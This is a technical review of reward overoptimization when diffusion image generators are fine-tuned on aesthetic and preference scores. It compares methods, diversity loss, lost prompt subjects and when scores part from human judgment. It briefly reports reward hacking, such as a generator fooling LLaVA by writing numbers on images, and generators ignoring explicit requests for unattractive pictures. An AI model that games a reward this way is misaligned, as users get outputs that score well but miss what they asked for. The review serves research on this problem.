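DDPO's corrected run produced stylized artwork, and the highest-scoring prompt that Clark and colleagues found was for an oil painting. Other evidence suggests that training with the LAION predictor should instead turn "a wolf" into a sharper wildlife photograph. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* describes the predictor as closer to a measure of photorealism, and Xu found that untouched photographs score near the top.

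The museum images in the same audit make this less surprising. The Metropolitan Museum's European paintings have a median score of 5.73, compared with 5.40 for its photographs. About 21% of the paintings score 6 or more, against 8% of the photographs. So paintings can score higher than photographs, even though most of the predictor's training images were photographs. The museum's photographs include work from nineteenth-century portrait studios, so the comparison may not hold for modern pictures of animals.

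The audit is more useful for predicting which looks training will avoid. In WikiArt, 38% of Impressionist paintings and 39% of Realist ones score at least 6, compared with 2% of Pop Art and seven of 2,782 Abstract Expressionist works.

Even a complete list of median scores could not settle which look wins, because strong optimization favours the extremes. Suppose a base model makes two kinds of picture equally often, and the scores within each kind follow a bell curve. Photographs average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and paintings average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Under the tilting formula, each kind's share is multiplied by

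exp(mean/β + variance/(2β²)).

At β = 1, photographs have a slight advantage because of their higher average. The two are level at β = 0.3. At β = 0.1, paintings are about 55 times as common as photographs, because a few of them score exceptionally well. A survey of typical pictures would have picked the wrong winner. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

The base model also matters, since the formula multiplies the score's effect by p₀. A look that the predictor rates highly but the base model almost never produces for "a wolf" starts at a disadvantage, and DDPO can reinforce only the images it samples. To forecast the final look, researchers would need to score many of the base model's images for the training prompts, rather than museum pieces or web photographs, and examine the highest scorers.

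### Reward models that read the prompt

Diffusion models often converge on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs even when they are trained on human-preference rewards, which depend on the prompt, so a prompt-blind score is not the whole problem. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026). The outputs may share a single style, for example, or be widely overexposed.

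To measure this convergence, the researchers built DivGenBench, 3,200 prompts with explicitly different requirements. A quarter of the prompts specify a person's identity, and the others specify an artistic style, a layout or a photographic tone. The researchers then used several methods to train FLUX.1 Dev, an earlier relative of FLUX.2, on HPS-v2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are newer policy-gradient algorithms in the same family as DDPO. D²-Align, the researchers' own method, trains on a corrected version of the reward.

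| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, no fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost three-quarters of the base model's style coverage. Faces also became more alike, and both older methods produced nearly identical faces from prompts for different people. When the prompt specified a dark "low key" picture or a black-and-white one, the models still produced their usual look.

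*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) reports much the same narrowing in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1 with ReFL, a gradient-based method. The faces grew more alike, spots of light kept appearing in the backgrounds, and three measures of diversity worsened as the reward rose. The narrowing therefore appears with different generators and with both main types of training algorithm.

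Chen and colleagues attribute the shared look to biases in the reward model. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same explanation, citing built-in preferences for certain styles, compositions and colours. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asked for minimalism, but HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked image that people would mark down. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores of glossy images like this one.

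D²-Align builds on that observation by learning a single correction in the space of CLIP text embeddings, then training the generator on the corrected reward. The resulting model's images were more varied than the base model's on all four of the benchmark's measures. D²-Align also raised the HPS-v2.1 score less than the older methods did, so gentler optimization may explain some of its advantage over them. But gentler optimization alone would hardly make the images more varied than the base model's. The main reason for caution is that the same team designed both the method and the benchmark.

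This result is compatible with Jena and colleagues' proof, even though D²-Align still maximizes an expected reward with no KL penalty, because the two findings concern different kinds of variety. DivGenBench uses different prompts to test for different styles, and the proof allows a different best image for each prompt. A model could return the same picture for every seed and still do well on the benchmark, provided the picture changed with the prompt. A less biased reward can restore variety across prompts, but the objective can still reduce variety across seeds.

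A prompt-reading reward can also contain a prompt-blind one. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine between its embedding e and the prompt's text embedding. Each text embedding can be split into the average over all prompts, m, and a part d_c that is specific to prompt c, which gives

score = e · m + e · d_c.

The first term has the same form as the LAION score and pulls every image in the same direction. The second term depends on the prompt. If m is large, or if the generator can raise the first term more easily than the second, training will push the images for every prompt toward a common look. This split is inferred from the scoring formula, and Chen and colleagues did not measure the size of the two terms. But it fits their finding that one correction, shared by all prompts, recovered much of the lost variety.

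Rewarding images for matching the prompt did not reliably increase style coverage. When Chen and colleagues added CLIPScore to the reward, Flow-GRPO's coverage recovered from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the base model's 0.179, but DanceGRPO's fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

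## What happens to the content the prompt asked for?

The LAION predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so a picture gets the same score whether or not it shows what the user asked for. Only what the base model learned before this training keeps a wolf in the pictures for the prompt "a wolf". After moderate training, the model still draws the requested subject and applies the learned style to new subjects too. Under stronger optimization, the subject can disappear. Rewards that depend on the prompt preserve the subject better, but some of them push the model away from plain, gloomy or ugly pictures even when the user wants one.

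A picture can fail its prompt in three ways:

- **Wrong style.** The subject is there, but in a style the prompt didn't ask for, such as a detailed painting in place of a simple drawing.
- **Missing subject.** The prompt asks for a fly and the picture has no fly.
- **Refused look.** The user asks for a quality most people dislike, such as blur or clashing colours, and the generator makes its usual attractive picture anyway.

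A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others. For example, a glossy oil painting of a fly would pass a test that checks only whether the picture contains a fly, even if the user wanted a pencil sketch.

### Why the subject survives at first

For a prompt c, the tilting formula from the previous section becomes

p(x | c) = p₀(x | c) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z_c.

The prompt affects which pictures the base model makes, but not how they score. Pictures with the requested subject therefore become more common if they score higher than pictures without it, and less common if they score lower.

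Suppose that for "an ant" the base model draws an ant in 95% of its pictures, and only flowers and leaves in the rest. The pictures with ants score 5.3 and the others 5.8. (These figures are invented.)

| Penalty strength β | Pictures with an ant |
|---|---|
| Base model | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

If the pictures without ants had scored lower than those with ants, the same training would have made ants more common. A subject that the predictor scores highly stays in the pictures because of its score, not because the prompt asked for it.

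DDPO compares each picture's score only with those of other pictures for the same prompt, but this doesn't stop the model from dropping what the prompt asked for. If a picture of a flower outscores the other pictures made for "ant", training still reinforces the steps that produced it.

Classifier-free guidance may also weaken during training. If fine-tuning pushes the noise estimates with and without the prompt toward the same look, guidance has less difference to amplify, so the prompt has less influence on every step. This is an inference from the guidance formula, not a measured effect.

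### The style spreads to new subjects

Black and colleagues tracked the aesthetic score of their DDPO model on prompts it hadn't trained on: 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters, chairs and coffee cups. They report that the gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

In the AlignProp comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues, DDPO gained 1.45 points on its training animals and 1.18 on new ones, so by a rough calculation 81% of the gain carried over. The same calculation gives 96% for AlignProp, which reached much higher scores.

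High transfer is ambiguous with this reward, because a model that answered every prompt with the same oil painting of a wolf would also transfer its entire gain, even to "a toaster". The curves therefore can't show whether the style carries over to new prompts or the model ignores the prompt, so someone has to look at the images. The examples that Black and colleagues show do depict the new animals and objects, but they were generated with hand-picked checkpoints from before the images deteriorated.

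At that stage the worst likely failure is a wrong style, and often there is no failure, because a prompt like "a toaster" doesn't specify a medium. The style becomes a problem when someone wants a plain product photograph. When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train a model on animal prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, the style it learned also spread to other subjects. But HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so that result is weak evidence of how well subjects would survive equally hard training on the LAION score.

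### Rewards that depend on the prompt

Clark and colleagues also trained a larger DRaFT model on a weighted sum of three rewards:

10 · PickScore + 2 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · aesthetic score.

The weights were chosen by looking at sample images, partly because the three gradients differ greatly in size. Judging by these weights, the aesthetic score seems to have had a minor role. Raising HPSv2 by 0.077, the gain DRaFT-1 achieved when trained on HPSv2 alone, adds as much to the weighted sum as raising the aesthetic score by about three points.

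The combined model almost always depicted "a raccoon washing dishes" faithfully, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so less than half the time. Clark and colleagues attribute the improvement to PickScore and HPSv2, which measure how close the image's embedding is to the prompt's. That explanation is plausible, but the raccoon prompt is only one example.

The same model sometimes drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple one, which Clark and colleagues call over-generalization. Detail presumably raised the reward for most training prompts, so the model learned to add it everywhere. Taking the prompt into account evidently did more to preserve the raccoon than the simple style.

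One of DDPO's other experiments had nearly the reverse problem. Black and colleagues wanted better prompt fidelity, so they combined their 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each generated picture in words. The reward was the recall version of BERTScore, which compares that description with the prompt:

R = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (pᵢ · dⱼ).

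Here m is the number of words in the prompt, and pᵢ and dⱼ are lists of numbers representing the i-th word of the prompt and the j-th word of the description. The reward scores each prompt word by its closest match in the description, so leaving out the bicycle lowers the reward but adding a sunset does not lower it.

DDPO training made the pictures match their prompts much better. The base model had never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given DDPO no successes to reinforce. The pictures for that prompt improved only because training on the other prompts helped. The improvement extended to new activities, such as a duck taking an exam.

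Nearly all the pictures also became cartoon-like, though the prompts hadn't asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly in cartoons in Stable Diffusion's training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the style change is a mild form of reward hacking, because it makes the pictures easier for LLaVA to describe but not necessarily better for people. Either way, a reward that measures only content or only style leaves the other free to change.

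### Is the animal still in the picture?

In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024), Uehara, Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with and without a KL penalty. The version without the penalty works much like DRaFT and AlignProp. They trained on common animals and then looked at images of animals that weren't on the training list.

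| Model | Aesthetic score | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Without KL penalty | 8.80 ± 0.08 | 6.03 |
| With KL penalty | 8.62 ± 0.16 | 0.34 |

The scores are almost equal, but the researchers describe the pictures very differently. They say that the penalized model's animals kept the distinctive features of their species. The other model stopped producing meaningful images once its score passed about 7. They single out its hippopotamus and crocodile as weak and say its scores fell short on those animals. Its average in the table is slightly higher, though, so someone who saw only the scores would probably have picked the worse model.

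This evidence is useful, but it consists of the researchers' impressions of sample images. They didn't count how many images contained the right animal, and an image can lose its meaning even if nothing replaces the crocodile.

A second paper from largely the same team, *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), includes a direct check for the prompted content. The team observes that the LAION predictor tends to give high scores even to images that disregard the prompt, so they ask LLaVA whether each image includes the thing the prompt named. Compared with human evaluators, LLaVA's answers had an F1 score of 1.0. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases that got a "yes", so 1.0 means LLaVA made no mistakes on the images they compared.

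A missing subject is therefore easy to detect when the prompt names a single animal. Researchers could report the share of images that pass this check alongside every aesthetic score. The check would not measure style, and it might become less accurate if it were part of the reward, since DDPO fooled the same model, LLaVA, by writing numbers on its pictures.

### Losing the fly without changing the model

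The subject of a prompt can be missing from the image even when nobody fine-tunes the generator. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that keep the weights fixed and adjust only the random noise that goes into an image. An earlier method, direct noise optimization (DNO), uses the reward's gradient to change that noise over many rounds. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced an image with a high aesthetic score and no fly in it.

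This happens even though the model's weights are unchanged and the prompt still enters at every step, because these experiments optimized the noise added during sampling as well as the starting noise. The network sets only the centre of each step, so an optimizer that can choose any added noise can move the picture anywhere. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a picture with 16,384 numbers while it removes the noise, so with 100 sampling steps, DNO can adjust about 1.6 million numbers to raise the score of one image.

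DNO tries to prevent this by keeping the noise statistically plausible. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, penalizes changes in the output instead. It minimizes

−reward + β · (S₀ − S),

where S adds up, over the sampling steps, the weighted squared length of the network's estimate of the direction toward more probable images. S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. They derive the penalty as a tractable stand-in for the KL divergence between the pictures from the new noise and those from the old.

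The stand-in is imperfect because a true KL divergence is never negative, while S₀ − S is negative whenever S exceeds S₀, so the optimizer can lower the penalty further by making S larger. Zhai and colleagues also measured drift with CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on their CLIP embeddings. They compared the optimized images with 900 ordinary images they had generated, 20 for each of DDPO's 45 animals. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

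In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons when both methods optimized for the aesthetic score, even though DNO's images scored higher. This is strong evidence that people cared little about the extra points. The study doesn't show how often the animal was missing, because participants could also have disliked DNO's unnatural textures and lighting. CMMD has the same limitation, since it rises when either the style or the subject changes.

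MIRA did less well against the simpler method of generating 50 ordinary pictures and keeping the one with the highest score. When both methods had the same computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture in only 53% of comparisons. Picking from ordinary pictures avoids images the base model would never make, but it can also lose the subject of the prompt. In the ant example, where every picture without an ant outscores every picture with one, the highest-scoring of 50 pictures would lack an ant 92% of the time.

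### Asking for an ugly picture

Users sometimes want blur, gloom or disorder, for example in satire or a picture about grief. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how image generators and reward models handle such requests.

The experiment used 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. A large vision-language model rewrote each caption to ask for the "bad" end of two to four aesthetic dimensions, drawn from 12 that included lighting, colour and detail. One caption about motorcyclists in a race became a request for a blurred, fragmented scene with the riders small and hard to notice. Ten generators then made one picture from each plain caption and one from each rewritten version.

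The table gives the average score for eight of the generators on HPSv3, a newer model related to HPSv2. Guo and colleagues scored both pictures against the plain caption, so the score should drop a lot for a generator that follows the user's request.

| Generator | Plain caption | Request for an unattractive picture | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| FLUX.1 Dev trained with DanceGRPO | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
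| FLUX Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

The DanceGRPO model, whose reward combined HPSv2.1 with a CLIP measure of prompt match, is the clearest case of a model failing to produce an unattractive look when the prompt asked for one. Its pictures for these prompts scored higher than the pictures FLUX.1 Dev made from plain captions. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the prompt for an unattractive look matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the plain caption. Guo and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge the matches, and its judgments agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

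The evidence for PickScore training is weaker. It roughly halved the drop for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but a test of how often the generator succeeded found no significant decline. That test is coarse because it counts even a slight move toward the requested look as a success. Guo and colleagues also used BLIP to compare images with their prompts, and the PickScore model's images matched about as well as the base model's. An image can therefore keep the requested subject but lose much of the requested ugliness.

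Guo and colleagues then gave reward models the unattractive prompt and both pictures, and recorded how often each model scored the better match higher.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP have had no preference training, and several of the other models started from one of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the prompts were not too complicated and that preference training introduced the bias. The conclusion about preference training is convincing for HPSv3, which did worse than chance. The conclusion about the prompts is less secure, because CLIP's accuracy and F1 score together imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in roughly 90% of pairs or more. A rule that always chose the uglier picture would therefore have done about as well as CLIP without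 understanding the prompt.

The study didn't include the LAION predictor, but that predictor gives each picture the same score under both prompts. If it ranks the sharp, bright picture higher for a user who wants one, it must also do so for a user who asked for the opposite. Xu's finding that blur lowers the LAION score suggests that it would often rank the wrong picture higher for the second user.

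Guo and colleagues answer the objection that blur and noise are technical flaws by arguing that only one of their 12 dimensions, clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers also blur pictures on purpose. They accept that a generator should please most people by default, but object when that default overrides an explicit request. Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, matched FLUX.1 Dev on plain captions and had by far the largest drop on the unattractive ones, so a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still make ugly ones when a user asks.

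## How fast does the score part from human judgment?

In the run with the most detailed record, the aesthetic score and the score from ImageReward, a model not used in training, both rose for the first 100 epochs. By epoch 200 the ImageReward score was just below its starting value, and by epoch 500 it was far below. A gradient-based method reached a similar state, also measured with ImageReward, in about 40 epochs. But ImageReward only approximates human judgment. No known study has had people rate images from successive checkpoints of such a run, so it is not yet clear when human ratings start to fall.

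### A run measured every 100 epochs

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with DDPO for 500 epochs, using 40 animal prompts and updating only LoRA weights. An epoch here is one round of generating images, scoring them and updating the weights. To evaluate a model, they generated 32 images per prompt (1,280 in total) and scored them with ImageReward. They also measured LPIPS-A, the average LPIPS distance between all the images regardless of prompt.

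| Epoch | Images scored so far | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 6,400 | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 12,800 | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 19,200 | 6.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 25,600 | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 32,000 | 6.82 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The second column assumes that one batch of 64 images is scored per epoch, using the batch size Lee and colleagues give. On that assumption, the average score is 6.70 after about 19,000 queries, close to the 6.63 that Black and colleagues reported for the wolf after 20,000.

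The aesthetic score and ImageReward diverged slowly at first, then quickly. The first 100 epochs added 0.68 to the aesthetic score and 0.06 to ImageReward. Between epochs 300 and 400, the aesthetic score gained only 0.14 while ImageReward lost 0.39. In the last 100 epochs, the aesthetic score stopped rising and ImageReward lost another 0.72, its largest drop. Nearly half of the total gain in aesthetic score came before ImageReward began to fall.

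This pattern matches the invented example in the opening section, except that a model replaces the human panel. ImageReward was highest at epoch 100, but the readings are so far apart that its true peak could be anywhere between the start and epoch 200.

Variety began to fall earlier. LPIPS-A never rose above its starting value, and by epoch 200 it had lost 0.08 of the 0.21 points it would lose by the end, while ImageReward had lost only 0.05 of its eventual 1.34. This makes sense because ImageReward, like the aesthetic predictor, scores pictures one at a time and so doesn't measure variety across them. Someone who cares about variety would stop this run sooner than someone who cares about individual pictures.

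### Runs that look alike until they don't

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds. At epoch 400, the standard deviation of the aesthetic score was 0.16, but for ImageReward it was 1.01, larger than the average. Two runs near 0.85 and one near −0.90 would produce almost exactly this ImageReward average and standard deviation. The individual results may have been different, but at least one run must have scored much lower on ImageReward than another.

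So the timing of the decline can vary widely between seeds, even when the model, prompts, optimizer and settings stay the same. A rule such as "stop at epoch 300" might work for one seed but stop training too late for another. The aesthetic score gives little warning of the decline, because it was similar in all three runs.

The same paper compares several methods at a single checkpoint each. TDPO is related to DDPO and is designed to limit overoptimization. DAS leaves the generator's weights unchanged and searches for high-scoring images while sampling. DAV, the paper's own method, alternates between such a search and training on the images it finds. The ± values are standard deviations.

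| Method | Checkpoint | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 5.40 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| DDPO | Epoch 400 | 6.83 ± 0.16 | 0.27 ± 1.01 | 0.48 ± 0.05 |
| TDPO | Epoch 100 | 6.78 ± 0.28 | 0.51 ± 0.47 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| DRaFT | Epoch 40 | 7.22 ± 0.22 | 0.19 ± 0.64 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |
| DAS | No training | 7.22 ± 0.01 | 1.07 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
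| DAV | Epoch 100 | 8.04 ± 0.07 | 0.95 ± 0.21 | 0.53 ± 0.03 |

DRaFT and DAS both reach an aesthetic score of 7.22. DRaFT's images score much lower than the base model's on ImageReward and are less varied. DAS's images score slightly higher than the base model's, with no loss of variety. It is therefore impossible to tell from an aesthetic score of 7.22 whether a model has been overoptimized, and no single score is a safe limit for every method.

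Lee and colleagues also tracked CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. They report that, like ImageReward, it fell sharply for the older methods. The decline is therefore less likely to be a quirk of ImageReward, though CLIPScore and the LAION predictor both rely on CLIP.

When a table compares methods at one checkpoint each, the results depend heavily on which checkpoints are chosen. Lee and colleagues took DDPO and DRaFT from the last checkpoint "before over-optimization". For DDPO they used epoch 400, although its average ImageReward had dropped below the base model's by epoch 200. Their criterion evidently allowed considerable decline and excluded only the final collapse. DDPO would have looked far worse at epoch 500, when its ImageReward was −0.44, and better at epoch 100, when it matched DAV's ImageReward at a much lower aesthetic score.

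### More updates, more overoptimization

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted the training reward on the horizontal axis and the score from a different reward model on the vertical axis. They call this cross-reward generalization, and they count it as a sign of overoptimization if the second score falls, or rises only slowly, as the training reward climbs. Because the plot leaves out training time, readers can compare a fast run and a slow run at the same aesthetic score.

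One experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animal prompts from the DDPO paper, scoring 256 images per epoch and using ImageReward as the judge. One version of DDPO followed the official code and made two weight updates per epoch. The other made 100 updates from the same number of images, so each update used 128 denoising steps instead of 6,400.

The version with 100 updates raised the aesthetic score faster but also overoptimized more, so its ImageReward was lower relative to the aesthetic score it had reached. Zhang and colleagues show these results as curves and don't state the score or epoch at which ImageReward starts to fall, so their experiment is better evidence of what worsens overoptimization than of when it starts.

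The two curves don't coincide, which suggests that a faster run can do more damage for each point of aesthetic score, as well as doing it sooner. Gao and colleagues used distance from the starting model to track overoptimization in language models, and that distance could also explain this result. Many small, noisy updates may move a model further from its starting point than a few well-averaged ones that reach the same score. Zhang and colleagues didn't report that distance, so this is a guess.

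The learning rate also differed, at 3 × 10⁻⁴ with two updates per epoch and 1 × 10⁻⁴ with 100. With AdamW, the optimizer they used, a single update moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate, so 100 smaller updates could move a weight up to about 17 times as far per epoch as two larger ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of smaller batches from that of more total movement.

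Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with HPSv2 as the reward and PickScore as the evaluator, and with the roles swapped. HPSv2 and PickScore are less independent because both start from the same version of CLIP. ImageReward starts from BLIP, so its disagreement with the aesthetic predictor is harder to attribute to a shared weakness.

They also looked at images from models that had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. Images from AlignProp, the gradient-based method similar to DRaFT, all looked like paintings in one style. DDPO's looked like photographs, with sunlight from similar angles and similar grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". A person can see immediately that a shark on grass is wrong, but the aesthetic score doesn't penalize it.

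The photographs are surprising because Black and colleagues' pictures turned into artwork under the same reward. The runs differed in several settings. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA weights, while Black and colleagues trained the whole denoising network. Apparently the look a model converges on can differ between set-ups even when the generator, prompts and reward are the same.

### Training on ImageReward, judging by aesthetic score

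Black and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with DDPO and used the LAION predictor as the held-out judge. A single model trained on four prompts:

- "a green colored rabbit"
- "four wolves in the park"
- "a dog and a cat"
- "a dog on the moon"

In a run with no KL penalty, the aesthetic score for the wolves dropped within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues call this significant overoptimization but add that it was neither severe nor unreasonably fast. They consider the images they show from 20,000 queries to be high quality.

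The ImageReward run used 25,000 queries on four prompts, or about 6,250 images per prompt. The 50,000-query run covered 45 animals, or about 1,100 images of each. By that measure, the ImageReward run trained much more on each prompt, but three of its four prompts still showed no such drop.

The aesthetic score for the wolves could also have dropped because the model learned to count. The LAION predictor doesn't measure whether a picture has the requested number of wolves. If it scores a crowded picture of four wolves lower than a good portrait of one, a model that learned to count correctly would lose aesthetic score while doing what the user asked. Black and colleagues didn't report how many wolves the pictures contained, or whether people liked them less. The result shows that the two scores can separate within 25,000 queries, but not which of them was closer to human opinion.

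### The onset times side by side

The table combines these runs with the ones from earlier sections in which researchers judged the images by eye.

| Source | Model and optimizer | Unit of training | Judge | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO | Epoch of 64 images | ImageReward | Below the base model by epoch 200, at a score of 6.44 |
| Lee and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT | Epoch of 64 images | ImageReward | Far below the base model by epoch 40, at a score of 7.22 |
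| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO, 2 updates per epoch | Epoch of 256 images | ImageReward | Grassy backgrounds by a score of 7; no turning point stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO, 100 updates per epoch | Epoch of 256 images | ImageReward | More overoptimization than with 2 updates; no turning point stated |
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT | Update of 4 images | Researchers' eyes | Collapsed by a score of 7, in a run of 2,000 updates |
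| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | Epoch | Researchers' eyes | Training stopped at epoch 7 to protect prompt fidelity |
| Uehara and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, reward gradients, no KL penalty | Aesthetic score | Researchers' eyes | No meaningful images past a score of about 7 |
| Black and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO trained on ImageReward | Reward query | Aesthetic score | One of four prompts declined within 25,000 queries |

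The numbers in the last column don't give a reliable ranking of the methods, because the amount of training in an epoch depends on the implementation. After 100 epochs of DDPO, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured an aesthetic score of 7.18 on their training animals, and Lee and colleagues measured 6.08 on theirs.

Steps, counted as weight updates, are no better for comparing experiments, because the number of images scored per update varies. A thousand updates took 64,000 scored images in the original DDPO set-up. They would take 128,000 and 2,560 in the two versions that Zhang and colleagues ran, and 4,000 in DRaFT's aesthetic experiment.

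A reward query is one image scored by the predictor in every run, so the number of queries is a fair measure of compute when scoring takes a lot of it. It is a poor measure of how strongly a run has optimized the score, because DRaFT uses the score's gradient, which shows how to change the image to raise the score, while DDPO uses only the score itself. The runs in the table also differ in learning rate, number of prompts and number of trainable weights.

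The relative speed of the decline also depends on whether it is measured in epochs or computing time. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DRaFT's ImageReward fell to about 0.2 in roughly a tenth as many epochs as DDPO took to reach 0.28. DRaFT used 1.7 GPU hours and DDPO used 72.2, more than 40 times as many.

KL divergence from the base model might be a better common scale. Uehara and colleagues reported it for their finished models. A series of KL values for each run would allow a fairer comparison, but most runs in the table don't have one.

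The rows loosely suggest that, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and short animal prompts, older methods without extra safeguards usually produce visible problems by the time the average aesthetic score reaches 7. DDPO takes tens of thousands of queries to reach that score, and gradient methods take far fewer. A decline measurable by another model can start earlier, at an aesthetic score of around 6.4 in the one run with regular readings. These numbers shouldn't be applied to newer generators or to the methods that reached higher scores without the same decline.

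### Where an average of 7.4 lies

The highest score given with a query count is 7.4, which Clark and colleagues report for DDPO after 50,000 queries. A typical image from that model scores almost a full point above 6.5, a level that only about one in 3,800 web images reaches, according to Schuhmann's counts.

LAION published no count of images scoring at least 7.4, but its counts for lower minimum scores allow a rough estimate. Raising the minimum from 6 to 6.25 divides the number of images by 4, and raising it from 6.25 to 6.5 divides it by 4.8. If each further quarter point also divided the number by 4.8, about 2,200 images, or one in a million, would score at least 7.4. The true number is probably lower, because the divisor was still growing. The same calculation gives less than one image in the whole collection at 8.94, the average score that AlignProp reached.

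The base model's own pictures are a fairer comparison than web images of every kind, since a base model asked for a wolf already produces a fairly attractive picture. Black and colleagues generated 50 wolf images with the base model and reported an average score of 5.95 with a standard error of 0.03. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 50 gives a standard deviation of about 0.21 for individual images. After 20,000 queries the average wolf image scored 6.63, about 3.2 standard deviations higher. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve, only about one in 1,500 of its wolf images would score that well. It would practically never produce one that scored 7.4, which is almost seven standard deviations above its average.

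These figures are approximate because the standard error is rounded. Still, they show that after only 20,000 queries, a typical output of the trained model would have been rare among the base model's outputs.

Schuhmann checked the predictor on existing web images. Oshima and colleagues checked it on images from generators that, as far as their results indicate, had not been trained on its score. Neither check covers images from a model trained to score well on the predictor.

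A picture that scores above 7 can still be good. More than half of Édouard Cortès's street scenes in WikiArt score above 7, and presumably many people like them. Cortès wasn't painting to raise the score, and his paintings scored well at least partly because of qualities that people also value. Optimizing against the predictor favors any feature that raises the score, whether or not people value it.

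### How far to trust ImageReward as the judge

*ImageReward* (2023) describes a model trained on 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. The model also takes the prompt into account, so a large fall in its score is a serious warning. Lee and colleagues averaged the score over 1,280 images, so the fall from 0.90 to −0.44 can't be due to chance in which images they sampled.

How quickly the score diverges from human judgment is less certain. *DPOK* (2023), which introduced a reinforcement learning method closely related to DDPO, compared several automatic scorers with human labels. For pairs of images for the same prompt, it counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image that people had rated better. CLIP's agreement with people depended strongly on the kind of prompt.

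| What the prompt tests | CLIP's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Colour | 82% |
| Location | 81% |
| Combination of objects | 71% |
| Number of objects | 66% |
| Complex prompts from real users | 55% |

On complex prompts, CLIP was barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. DPOK concluded from the same test that ImageReward was the better choice for training. This supports using ImageReward as a judge, but the images in the first four categories came from a pretrained generator that had not been tuned to a reward. ImageReward could be more or less accurate on the grassy, sunlit output of a late DDPO checkpoint.

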